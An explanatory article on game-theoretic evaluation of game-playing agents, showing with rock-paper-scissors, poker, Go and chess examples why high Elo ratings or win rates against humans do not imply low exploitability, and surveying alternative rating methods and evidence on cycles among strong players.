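# Why high Elo ratings and win rates against humans do not imply low exploitability

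## What do an Elo rating, a win rate and exploitability each measure?

An Elo rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has faced. Exploitability measures how much a player would lose, on average, to whichever opponent is worst for it. Researchers use both to describe the strength of programs that play chess, Go, poker and video games, and the same program can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. Arpad Elo designed his rating for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Exploitability comes from game theory and rests on a theorem about two-player games that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

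### Strategies, best responses and equilibria

A strategy, called a "policy" in machine learning, is a rule for what to do in every situation of a game. The rule can include random choices, such as bluffing with a particular hand one time in ten. A trained neural network is also a strategy, because it assigns a probability to every legal move in any position.

The theory is simplest for two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. We write u(A, B) for the average payoff to a player using strategy A against an opponent using strategy B. The opponent's average payoff is then −u(A, B).

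A best response to a strategy is one that does as well as possible against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who throws Scissors too often is to throw Rock every time. Best responses are hard to find in larger games, but *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that once one side's strategy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-player problem for the other side.

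A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) defines the value through von Neumann's theorem. By this theorem, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee against any opponent equals the lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold any opponent.

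An equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average in a symmetric game, where both players have the same options and payoffs. To see why, let P and Q be an equilibrium pair.

1. The first player could drop P and copy Q. Both sides would then play the same strategy, and the average payoff would be zero. Since no change helps in equilibrium, P must already earn at least zero against Q.
2. The second player could drop Q and copy P, which would also bring the payoff to zero. So Q must already hold P to zero or less. The equilibrium payoff, and with it the value of the game, is exactly zero.
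3. Now let the second player switch from Q to any other strategy X. The switch cannot help the second player, so P still earns at least zero against X.

X could be any strategy, including one that someone built with full knowledge of P. The guarantee holds on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose a game, or a whole evening of poker, through bad luck.

Many games favour one seat, so their value is not zero. An extreme case is Dark Hex on a three-by-three board, a connection game in which neither player sees the other's stones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computed its value as exactly 1 for the player who moves first, which means that this player has a strategy that wins every time. For phantom tic-tac-toe, which hides moves in the same way, the value is about 0.67. The usual remedy is to let the players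 alternate seats. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues) observes that the value of a pair of games is then zero, even if nobody knows the value of a single game.

An equilibrium strategy does not guarantee large wins. It can profit when the opponent makes mistakes, as *Student of Games* (2021) notes, but how much it profits depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each sign with probability one third and breaks even on average against every opponent, including weak ones.

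### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is the value of the game minus the payoff that the strategy gets against a best response:

exploitability(A) = value − u(A, best response to A)

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy guarantees the value of the game. Johanson and colleagues describe it as the extra amount a player loses to a worst-case adversary by using this strategy instead of an optimal one. Exploitability counts only this extra loss, so any strategy for the second player in small Dark Hex has zero exploitability, even though that player loses every game to correct play.

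An agent that plays both seats needs a strategy for each, and the literature combines the two results by either adding or averaging them. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used software library for research on games, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players, so in a two-player game it is half as large. The game's value cancels out of the sum because it is added for one player and subtracted for the other, so researchers can compute an agent's exploitability without solving the game, provided that they can find the best responses. Exploitability has the same unit as the game's payoffs. Poker researchers usually give it in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

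Finding a true best response requires a calculation over the entire game, which is infeasible in chess or Go, but results against actual opponents still give partial information. If a player wins an average of 0.4 per game against an agent in a symmetric game, a best response wins at least that much, so 0.4 is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) relies on this bound, using programs trained only to beat one particular Go program. Even if an agent has beaten every opponent so far, those results put no upper limit on how much a better-chosen opponent could win from it.

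### Win rates and Elo ratings

A win rate is an average over a pool, which is the set of opponents a player met and how often it met each one. Chess scoring, which Elo ratings also use, counts a draw as half a win. If opponent j makes up a share w_j of the games and the player's average score against that opponent is p_j, the overall score is the sum of w_j × p_j. Exploitability depends instead on the player's worst average score against any possible opponent, including opponents whose strategies no one has ever played.

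The Elo system turns such scores into one number per player. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the standard prediction for a game between player i, rated r_i, and player j, rated r_j:

predicted score of i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Equal ratings give a predicted score of one half. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. The predicted score is then 1/1.316, or about 76%.

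After each game the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new r_i = old r_i + K × (actual score − predicted score)

The constant K determines how much each result changes a rating. The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), sets it at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. A player with a 200-point lead over the opponent has an expected score of 0.76. If that player's K is 20, a win adds 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points, a draw subtracts 5.2 and a loss subtracts 15.2. The player therefore needs an average score of 0.76 per game against such opponents to keep the same rating.

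Over many games, Elo ratings settle. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the ratings stop changing, apart from noise, when each player's total predicted score equals their total actual score. The predictions based on these ratings can still be too high against one opponent and too low against another, as long as the errors cancel.

Elo ratings are meaningful only as differences between players in the same pool. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference r_j − r_i. FIDE calls its own scale arbitrary. A 2800 rating on a list of humans is therefore not comparable to a 2800 rating on a list of chess programs unless the two groups have played enough games against each other to put the lists on a common scale. Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent's rating can rise merely because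 someone adds many copies of an opponent it beats.

### A strategy with a high rating and the worst possible exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out all of these numbers by hand. A win again scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0.

A player called Always-Rock throws Rock in every game. It meets a fresh opponent each time, drawn at random from a pool in which 80% throw Scissors, 15% throw Rock and 5% throw Paper. It beats the first group, ties with the second and loses to the third, so its score is

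0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.875, or 87.5%.

We can express this as a rating by treating the whole pool as one opponent rated 0. The Elo formula then predicts 87.5% for a player rated 400 × log10(0.875/0.125) = 400 × log10(7), or about 338. FIDE's conversion table, which follows a slightly different curve, gives 322 points for a score of 87% and 336 for 88%. In chess, a gap of this size separates a player rated 2800, a level only a handful of people have reached, from one rated about 2460.

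The best response to Always-Rock is to play Paper in every game. Always-Rock then averages a payoff of −1, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible when payoffs range from −1 to +1.

A second player picks each sign with probability one third. Against any opponent, in the pool or outside it, this player wins a third of its games, ties a third and loses a third, which is a score of 50%. Its rating is therefore level with the pool's, and its exploitability is zero.

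| Strategy | Score against the pool | Elo relative to the pool | Payoff against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Rock | 87.5% | +338 | −1 | 1 |
| Uniform random | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-Scissors | 45% | −35 | −1 | 1 |
| Always-Paper | 17.5% | −269 | −1 | 1 |

Always-Rock is the best response to this pool, so no strategy could earn a higher rating from it. Someone who tuned an agent for rating alone would therefore end up with Always-Rock.

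Always-Rock's rating of 338 depends on the pool of opponents. If the shares of Scissors and Paper are swapped, so that 80% of opponents throw Paper, its score falls to 12.5% and its rating to −338, while its exploitability stays at 1. Even in the original pool, the rating doesn't predict how Always-Rock does against Always-Paper. Always-Rock is rated 607 points higher, so the formula predicts that it will score 97% in a match between them, but it loses every game.

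Something similar happens in less contrived games. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning method for 100,000 episodes of Leduc poker, a miniature poker game for which a computer can find exact best responses. The agent lost 0.72 per game to a strategy very close to equilibrium. Its NashConv was 4.78, so best responses would have won about 2.39 per game, more than three times as much. Uniformly random play had a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a random player. Even a match against a nearly perfect opponent gave little idea of the worst case, because an equilibrium strategy minimizes its own worst-case loss without targeting the opponent's weaknesses.

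### "Beats every human" and "plays the equilibrium"

Reports on game-playing programs often call a program superhuman, meaning that it can beat the best human players in ordinary matches. This is a claim about its score against a pool of people. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about exploitability, namely that the program plays the equilibrium and has more or less solved the game.

An agent with low exploitability will usually do well against humans. An equilibrium player does not lose on average to anybody, and Rudolph and colleagues remark that in complex games even an agent whose exploitability is low but above zero tends to beat its opponents reliably. But winning against humans does not imply low exploitability, for the same reason that winning did not imply it for Always-Rock. Human champions are one pool of opponents with shared habits, and a program can be excellent against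 all of them while it has a weakness that none of them has looked for. In Go, programs stronger than any human lost to opponents that amateurs could beat.

As Timbers and colleagues note, researchers usually evaluate agents by match results and Elo ratings in games where both players see the whole position, such as chess and Go. In games with hidden information, the standard measure is exploitability. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) still follows this split. It uses exploitability for hidden-information games and Glicko-2, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, for games where both players see everything. Someone who follows news about Go programs may therefore never see an exploitability figure.

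The way these programs learn also suggests that they play an equilibrium strategy. In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions, so it can't come to depend on the habits of particular human opponents. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that principled self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and could in principle solve any finite game of this kind with enough computing power and memory. They attribute the successes of self-play in chess, Go, poker and the video game Dota 2 to this convergence. It therefore seems natural to conclude that a self-play program that beats everyone has reached the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues describe the same hope before they report evidence against it.

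The theorems are about idealised procedures. In fictitious play, one of the oldest, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, then adds that response to their own average. The exploitability of the average falls to zero, but the latest version may be as exploitable as ever. Playing the average means picking one of the past versions at random before each game and following it to the end. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only to beat its current self goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, yet each has exploitability 1, and only an equal mixture of all three is the equilibrium.

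Gentler learning rules can also cycle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a broad family of them in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every available action. They proved that nearly every run repeatedly comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, even while the average strategy over time approaches equilibrium. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) shows the same oscillation in Matching Pennies, a two-sided version of the coin-guessing game, when an agent trains against the latest version of itself.

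A large trained network is very different from these procedures. It is typically a single late version, not an average over the whole history of training. Its training did not compute exact best responses, since finding each one would be a full learning problem. The network has also visited only a tiny share of the situations in the game. It must generalise to the rest, where the proofs for idealised play do not cover its behaviour. Even with exact calculation, the approach can be slow. Rudolph and colleagues ran 512 rounds of fictitious play in a variant of phantom tic-tac-toe, which is played on a three-by-three board, and measured an exploitability of 0.29, while the best of the other exact methods got below 0.001. When they trained a neural network for ten million steps on the standard version of the game, using one of the better current methods, its exploitability was about 0.14.

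Newer methods narrow the gap by adding a penalty that keeps the agent close to a reference strategy, which stops the circling and lets the latest version itself converge. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), one such method provably reaches an equilibrium, while another has a guarantee only for a softened kind of equilibrium, so its exploitability stays above zero however long it trains. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that learning with such a penalty comes close to an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of game states. That guarantee is useful for a small card game, but Timbers and colleagues count around 10^170 decision points in Go, so the proof gives no assurance there about any training run that a computer could finish.

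## Why does a rating put no limit on how badly an agent can lose?

The convergence proofs for self-play guarantee little about a large trained network, so claims about its strength are based mostly on match results. Those results measure the agent's average performance against a pool of opponents, while exploitability depends on its performance against whichever possible strategy does best against it. An agent with a high average can still lose to that strategy as badly as the game allows.

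### An average over the pool and a minimum over all strategies

Let opponent j play a share w_j of an agent's games, and let p_j be the agent's average score against that opponent, between 0 and 1. The agent's overall score is s, so it drops 1 − s of a point per game on average. Opponent j cannot account for more than the whole of that loss:

w_j × (1 − p_j) ≤ 1 − s, and therefore p_j ≥ 1 − (1 − s)/w_j

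An agent that scores 99% overall must score at least 90% against an opponent it faces in a tenth of its games. But it could lose every game against an opponent it faces in only one game in a hundred. Its overall score implies nothing about how it would do against a strategy outside the pool, because it has played no games against that strategy.

Suppose a strong chess program is altered to resign whenever the opponent's first two moves push the pawns at the far left and far right of the board one square each. If nobody in the pool opens this way, every game against the pool goes as before, and all the players keep their scores and ratings. But a player who knows about the change can win every game against the program with either colour, so its exploitability is now 1, the maximum.

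Instead of resigning, the program could misjudge the positions that follow from those two pawn moves, and the effect on its rating would be the same. The construction works in any game where an opponent can steer play into situations that the pool avoids. A trained network must also act in those situations, and its results against the pool provide no evidence about what it does there.

*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) studies algorithms that build a population of strategies by adding one best response at a time. It defines restricted exploitability, for which the best response must come from the population, and full exploitability, for which it can be any strategy in the game. Full exploitability is therefore always at least as large as restricted exploitability. The paper's main convergence theorem is about restricted exploitability, so it doesn't limit how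 much more a strategy outside the population could win.

### A counter-strategy that is rare but not absent

Adding the missing strategy to the pool does not help much if it remains rare. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its ordinary games and loses every game against one counter-strategy, which it meets once in 1,000 games. Its overall score is

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.989, or 98.9%.

A score of 99% corresponds to a rating 798 points above the pool's, and a score of 98.9% to a rating 782 points above it. An opponent that beats the agent every time has therefore lowered its rating by about 17 points.

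| Share of games against the counter-strategy | Overall score | Elo relative to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.0% | +798 |
| 0.1% | 98.9% | +782 |
| 1% | 98.0% | +677 |
| 10% | 89.1% | +365 |
| 50% | 49.5% | −3 |

Every row describes the same agent, with an exploitability of 1. Its rating falls only as more opponents use the counter-strategy.

Noise would also hide the 17-point difference. In 100 games, the agent has less than a 10% chance of meeting the counter-strategy even once. The difference between 98.9% and 99% reaches two standard errors only after about 40,000 games. Someone reading the lost games might spot the pattern much sooner, but losses to the counter-strategy count the same as any others in the rating.

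Developers can make the problem worse by choosing agents based on their results against a fixed set of opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle agents, which exploit the quirks of those opponents but can be exploited in turn. Always-Rock is one such agent.

### What Elo leaves out about opponents in the pool

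Ratings also lose information about the opponents an agent has met. The results can be written as a table with one row per player, showing that player's score against each of the others. Elo only matches each player's predicted total to the actual one, so when all pairings are equally common, the ratings depend only on the row sums. Many different tables have the same row sums. For example, Always-Rock, Always-Paper and Always-Scissors have the same sums as three players who settle every game by tossing a coin. Elo therefore gives the three fixed strategies the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, although their real scores against each other are all 0% or 100%.

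Balduzzi and colleagues worked out exactly when one number per player is enough. Write L(i, j) for the logarithm of the odds that player i beats player j, log(p_ij / p_ji). Under the Elo formula, L(i, j) is proportional to the rating difference r_i − r_j. Around any three players, these differences cancel out:

(r_i − r_j) + (r_j − r_k) + (r_k − r_i) = 0

Elo can therefore reproduce the true win rates only if

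L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i) = 0

for every three players. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient. It always fails in a cycle, because each player is the favourite against the next and all three terms are positive.

When the condition fails, there is still only one way to split the table of log-odds into these two parts. The first part consists of differences between ratings, where a player's rating is its average log-odds against the field. The second part is cyclic, and every player's average in it is zero. Elo roughly captures the first part and discards the second.

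The paper's example comes from Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined a policy network, which proposes moves, with a value network, which estimates who is winning. Its developers also had results for variants that relied on one of the two networks, and for an older program, Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to seven AlphaGo variants and Zen, then looked at three of them that formed a cycle, each beating the next.

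| Pairing | Elo's prediction | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network version against policy-network version | 41% | 70% |
| Policy-network version against Zen | 67% | 100% |
| Zen against value-network version | 42% | 60% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. This example doesn't establish how common such cycles are across a whole game, but it involved serious programs playing one of the most studied games in the world.

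Elo can be misleading even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe three players. The first narrowly beats the other two, and the second crushes the third. If the first scores 55% against each opponent and the second scores 95% against the third, the first averages 55% and the second averages (45 + 95)/2 = 70%. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo ranks players by average score when all pairings are equally common. It therefore ranks the second player highest, even though the first beats everyone and has the highest worst-case score in this pool.

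Arpad Elo, as quoted by Bertrand and colleagues, aimed only to estimate a player's strength "as computed from his performance in competition with other players".

### Copies and schedules

Ratings depend on averages, so they change when someone adds a copy of an existing player. Suppose Always-Rock, Always-Paper and Always-Scissors start with equal ratings, and a second Always-Scissors joins them. If everyone plays everyone else once, Rock now scores 2 points out of 3, each Scissors scores 1.5 and Paper scores 1.

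The new ratings follow from these totals. By symmetry, Rock ends up as far above Scissors as Paper ends up below. Let x be the odds that Elo gives Rock against Scissors, so that the odds of Rock against Paper are x². Rock's predicted total must equal its actual total:

x²/(1 + x²) + 2x/(1 + x) = 2

This simplifies to x³ − x² − 2 = 0, which gives x ≈ 1.70. Rock's lead over Scissors is then 400 × log10(1.70), or about 92 points, and its lead over Paper is about 183 points. Elo now predicts that Rock beats Paper 74% of the time, although Rock never does. With ten copies of Scissors instead of two, Rock leads Paper by 768 points and the prediction rises to 98.8%, even though the strategies and their exploitability have not changed.

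Copies of a player also distort ratings when the players form no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time.

The schedule of games has a similar effect. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the log-odds condition fails, at least two schedules give the same players different final ratings. Any fixed schedule that connects all the players leads to exactly one set of final ratings, so the ratings settle and look reliable even though another schedule would have produced different ones.

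Their proof uses schedules in which only some pairs meet, as the three Go programs can illustrate. Suppose the value-network version had played both of the others, but the policy-network version had never played Zen. Zen's 60% win rate against the value-network version would put Zen 70 points above it, and the value-network version's 70% win rate against the policy-network version would put those two 147 points apart. Zen would then be rated about 218 points above the policy-network version, and Elo would give Zen a 78% chance of beating a program that in fact won every game against it.

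### Do better rating systems help?

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional Elo, or mElo, that keeps some of the cyclic part. In its simplest form, each player i has a rating r_i and two further coordinates, a_i and b_i. The predicted log-odds of i beating j are

r_i − r_j + a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j

mElo can represent rock-paper-scissors by giving the three players equal ratings and spacing their coordinates evenly around a circle. The extra term then favours each player against the next one around. For the three Go programs, mElo correctly predicted the favourite in every pairing. Its predicted win rates were 72%, 98% and 55%, and the actual rates were 70%, 100% and 60%.

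But the extra coordinates need a lot of data. Tang and colleagues tested Elo's assumption that a fixed number per player explains the results. They used eight datasets, ranging from online chess and professional tennis to votes between chatbots, and rejected the assumption in all eight. Yet plain Elo predicted upcoming games better than mElo in tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the board game renju. Players in these datasets averaged between 39 and 201 games each, too few to estimate the extra coordinates well. mElo did better on data from the card game Hearthstone, which covered 27 types of deck with thousands of games each.

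Nash averaging, from the same paper as mElo, handles copies of an agent in the pool. It defines a game in which two people each pick an agent, and the payoff, taken from the results table, is the log-odds that the first pick beats the second. The equilibrium of this game is usually a mixture of agents. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture. With two copies of Scissors in the pool, the equilibrium gives Rock and Paper a third each and splits the last third between the copies. All four agents get a rating of zero, the same rating that Rock, Paper and Scissors get without the extra copy.

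This comes closer to a worst-case measure because the hardest opponents to beat count most. But the equilibrium can jump when the data change slightly, and Lanctot and colleagues object in their paper on social choice that the results can be highly sensitive to which agents take part. They recommend voting rules instead, with each game or task as a voter. Their preferred rule, maximal lotteries, ignores copies and identifies groups of agents that form cycles.

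*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends protection against copies to games with any number of players, including games that are not zero-sum. The method starts from a joint plan for all players in which nobody could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from committing to it, which is never positive. Many such plans exist, so the method selects one that makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, then the next largest, and so on. One application treats Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from language models, as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses the prompt.

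All of these methods start from a table of results, which omits any strategy that nobody has played. Suppose a pool contains only Always-Rock and Always-Scissors. Nash averaging puts all its weight on Rock and gives it the top rating, because Rock beats Scissors. If a single Always-Paper player joins, the three strategies tie. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and Marris and colleagues define a rating as a summary of how good a strategy is in relation to the other available strategies. Glicko-2's margin of uncertainty does not account for missing strategies either. It depends on the number of games and the variability of the player's results, as *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* explains, so it concerns the player's rating within the pool.

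Elo remains a sensible way to rank agents by their typical results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared how quickly ranking methods approached a known correct order as data came in, using synthetic scores and Atari game results. Elo was consistently reliable despite its theoretical flaws, although a newer method clearly beat it on the Atari data.

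### When the ranking depends on the pool

A recent card-game experiment shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) used five training recipes to produce agents for two-player Exploding Kittens, in which a player who draws the exploding card without a card to defuse it loses. Kumar then compared the agents over 1.33 million games.

In the A-plus recipe, an agent played at least 40% of its training games against fixed opponents, such as a random player and a rule-based program, rather than copies of itself. When the 20 highest-rated agents played each other, the three A-plus agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th by number of opponents beaten. But A-plus was the best recipe against all four outside opponents: the random player, the rule-based program and both of the language models that Ananda Kumar tested. Among the 20 agents, rank within the group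 did not predict rank against the language models. The correlation was −0.28 for the Elo-style ranking and −0.12 for the ranking by opponents beaten.

The ranking also depended on how results were counted. In a round robin of 50 agents, the highest-rated agent ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it lost 11 of its 49 matches. It won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all possible trios formed a cycle, in which each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other, so no ranking could put all three in the right order.

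Ananda Kumar trained each recipe from only one random seed, so the comparison between recipes could come out differently in another run. The disagreement between the rankings does not depend on that, and it appeared in both tournaments. These figures don't show how exploitable any agent is. The overall champion won at least 49% of its games against each of its 49 round-robin opponents, but none of them had trained specifically to beat it.

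### Human opponents as a pool

Human champions of a game tend to use an unusually narrow range of strategies because they study the same openings, learn from the same famous games and copy whatever works for their rivals. Adding another hundred professionals to the pool may therefore add many games but few new strategies. Human experts also rarely play moves that they all consider bad, so if only such moves expose an agent's weakness, it can remain undiscovered after any number of games against them.

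Records of human play also cover few of the possible pairings. The chess data that Tang and colleagues used contain 11.6 million online games between about 185,000 players, so at most 0.07% of the possible pairs played each other. Online platforms usually match players with similar ratings, so a low-rated player who had found a way to beat the top program might never get to play it.

Exhibition matches against champions are shorter still. A program that wins all five games of a match could still have a true loss rate of up to 45% against that opponent, at the usual 95% confidence level. Luck has a larger role in poker, so even the average takes far more play to measure. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had each pair of language models play 20,000 hands, and dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. Playing more hands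 gives a more precise average against the same opponents, but doesn't test a model against new ones.

Perhaps the most important difference is that human opponents rarely get to train against the program. Professionals prepare for particular rivals, but a champion who meets a new program may have only a few of its published games to study. An exploiter can play a frozen copy of the program as often as needed and learn from every result. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes such a test for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze Solly at several stages of its training and trained separate opponents against each version, one for every position at the table. These opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version and still won about 0.25 against more advanced versions.

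## How nontransitive are real games, and do the cycles vanish among strong players?

An exploiter that beats a highly rated agent but loses to much weaker players completes a cycle. If cycles were rare among strong players, a high rating would be better evidence, though not proof, that an agent is hard to exploit. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that real games have roughly this property. Other researchers have since looked for this pattern in records of human games of chess and Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

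### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind picture all of a game's strategies that make no random choices, arranged vertically by skill. The width at each height represents how far strategies of that skill beat each other in cycles. For games that people play for enjoyment, the team expects the shape of a spinning top, with a narrow tip at the bottom, a wide middle and a narrow stem at the top.

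Players can be mediocre in many ways. One attacks too early and another defends too long, and some of these styles happen to beat others. Only a few strategies are close to perfect. Few are close to the worst possible either, because a player trying to lose to everybody has to recognise good moves to avoid them.

The strict version of the hypothesis divides strategies into layers, so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in the lower ones. From the top down, the layers get larger up to some point and then smaller. All members of a cycle must belong to the same layer, because a cycle that spanned several layers would need a strategy that beats one in a higher layer, which is impossible.

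### Why most games contain very long cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that cycles can be enormous. Their proof uses the opening moves of a game as a code. Suppose each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves at a stage when either player could still win. With n bits, a player can choose between 2^n messages. The theorem says that for any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^n strategies (rounded down to a whole number), the game contains strategies that produce exactly those results. The proof constructs them:

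1. Write down the table and number its strategies.
2. A player using strategy i opens with moves that spell out the number i. The opponent, using strategy j, spells out j.
3. Both strategies contain a copy of the table, which gives the intended result when i meets j.
4. Every result is still possible, so both players choose the rest of their moves to bring about the intended one. If the table says that i loses, the first player throws the game.

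In the table for a cycle of three, strategy 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. When strategies 1 and 3 meet, their opening moves reveal both numbers, and strategy 1 then loses on purpose.

Tic-tac-toe players can each send 5.58 bits of information through their moves before the result is settled. Since 2^5.58 is about 47.8, any pattern of results among 47 strategies occurs somewhere in tic-tac-toe, including a single cycle that runs through all of them. Go allows at least 1,000 bits. To show this, each player fills one half of the board, which has 180 points, and the centre point stays empty. Each player encodes a message in the order of their stones, which has 180!, or about 2^1094, possibilities, and either player can still lose afterwards by resigning. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

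Czarnecki and colleagues note that these strategies are very weak. Anyone who uses one deliberately loses when the opponent's opening moves encode a certain number, like the altered chess program that resigned after two particular pawn moves. The theorem proves that long cycles exist but doesn't show at what skill level they occur, a criticism one reviewer made in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). The reviewer added that the construction seems to work in almost any game with a sequence of moves, even one with random payoffs at the end, so it can't explain what is special about the games people enjoy.

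### Sorting agents into Nash clusters

The evidence for a narrow top therefore has to come from measurements. Nobody can list every strategy of a real game, so Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies from nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Hex and Go, on tiny boards. They built agents using the standard methods of alpha-beta search, which looks a set number of moves ahead, and Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves from many simulated continuations. They varied the search depth or the number of simulations to get agents of different strengths, and also included agents that tried to lose. The agents then played each other to fill in a table of results.

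Such a table rarely splits neatly into layers, because a single upset can merge several of them. The team therefore used a looser method, Nash clustering:

1. Find the equilibrium mixture of agents, as in Nash averaging. The agents that it uses form the first cluster.
2. Remove these agents and find the equilibrium among the rest. The agents it uses form the second cluster.
3. Continue until no agents are left.

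A larger cluster indicates more cycling at that level. If the agents form a perfect ranking, every cluster has one member, while Rock, Paper and Scissors form a single cluster of three.

A higher cluster as a whole never does worse than a lower one, but its individual members can. Suppose we add a fourth strategy to Rock, Paper and Scissors, one that always beats Rock and loses to the other two. It averages −1/3 against an equal mixture of the original three, so the equilibrium doesn't use it. It is therefore alone in the second cluster, even though it always beats Rock, which is in the first.

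In most of the games, the clusters were small at the top and bottom and larger in the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar though less regular shape in the training league of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. A league is a population of agents that train against each other. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes another test, which paired strategies from early, middle and late training with random alternatives from the league's 888 strategies. Late in training, players mostly did best to keep their current strategy whatever the opponent did, which broadly supports the hypothesis.

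The NeurIPS reviewer asked whether a table of random results would produce the same bulge in the middle. For simple counts of cycles, it would. Suppose an agent beats a fraction x of the N other agents in a table and loses to the rest. Every three-way cycle through this agent contains one opponent that it beats and one that beats it, so there can be at most

x × (1 − x) × N²

such cycles. With 100 other agents, the limit is 2,500 for an agent that beats half of them, but only 475 for one that beats 95%. The best and worst agents in any table therefore belong to few cycles, whatever game they play.

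If coin tosses decided every pairing, the first Nash cluster would contain half of all the agents on average, so a plot of cluster sizes would be widest at the top. A small first cluster is therefore evidence of real order among the sampled agents.

### Cycles among human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, pointed out that all these agents were artificial. A chess engine with a limited search depth does not play like a weak human, so the shape might be different for people. Sanjaya and colleagues collected more than a billion game records from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. From Lichess, they sampled 120,000 games for each month since 2013.

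Most pairs of players never meet, so Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. Each entry in their table is the average result between two bands, with both colours counted equally. They computed Nash clusters and counted three-way cycles. Both measures peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700 in every year and on both websites, and fell towards both ends of the scale.

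Sanjaya and colleagues also used the chess table to test how such cycles affect training. They simulated a fixed-size population that repeatedly replaced its oldest member with a strategy that beat the current population on average. Populations of 50 or more climbed steadily towards the top. The largest clusters contained about 50 rating bands, so a population of this size could hold nearly a whole cluster and was less likely to cycle within it.

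*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to over 10,000 Xiangqi games from the website PlayOK and found the same shape. Three-way cycles were most common among rating bands that won between 40% and 60% of the time. This is also where the limit x(1 − x)N² is highest, so the cycle counts add little support for the hypothesis. The data are also sparse, since 10,000 games spread evenly over just 50 rating bands would provide about eight games for each pair of bands.

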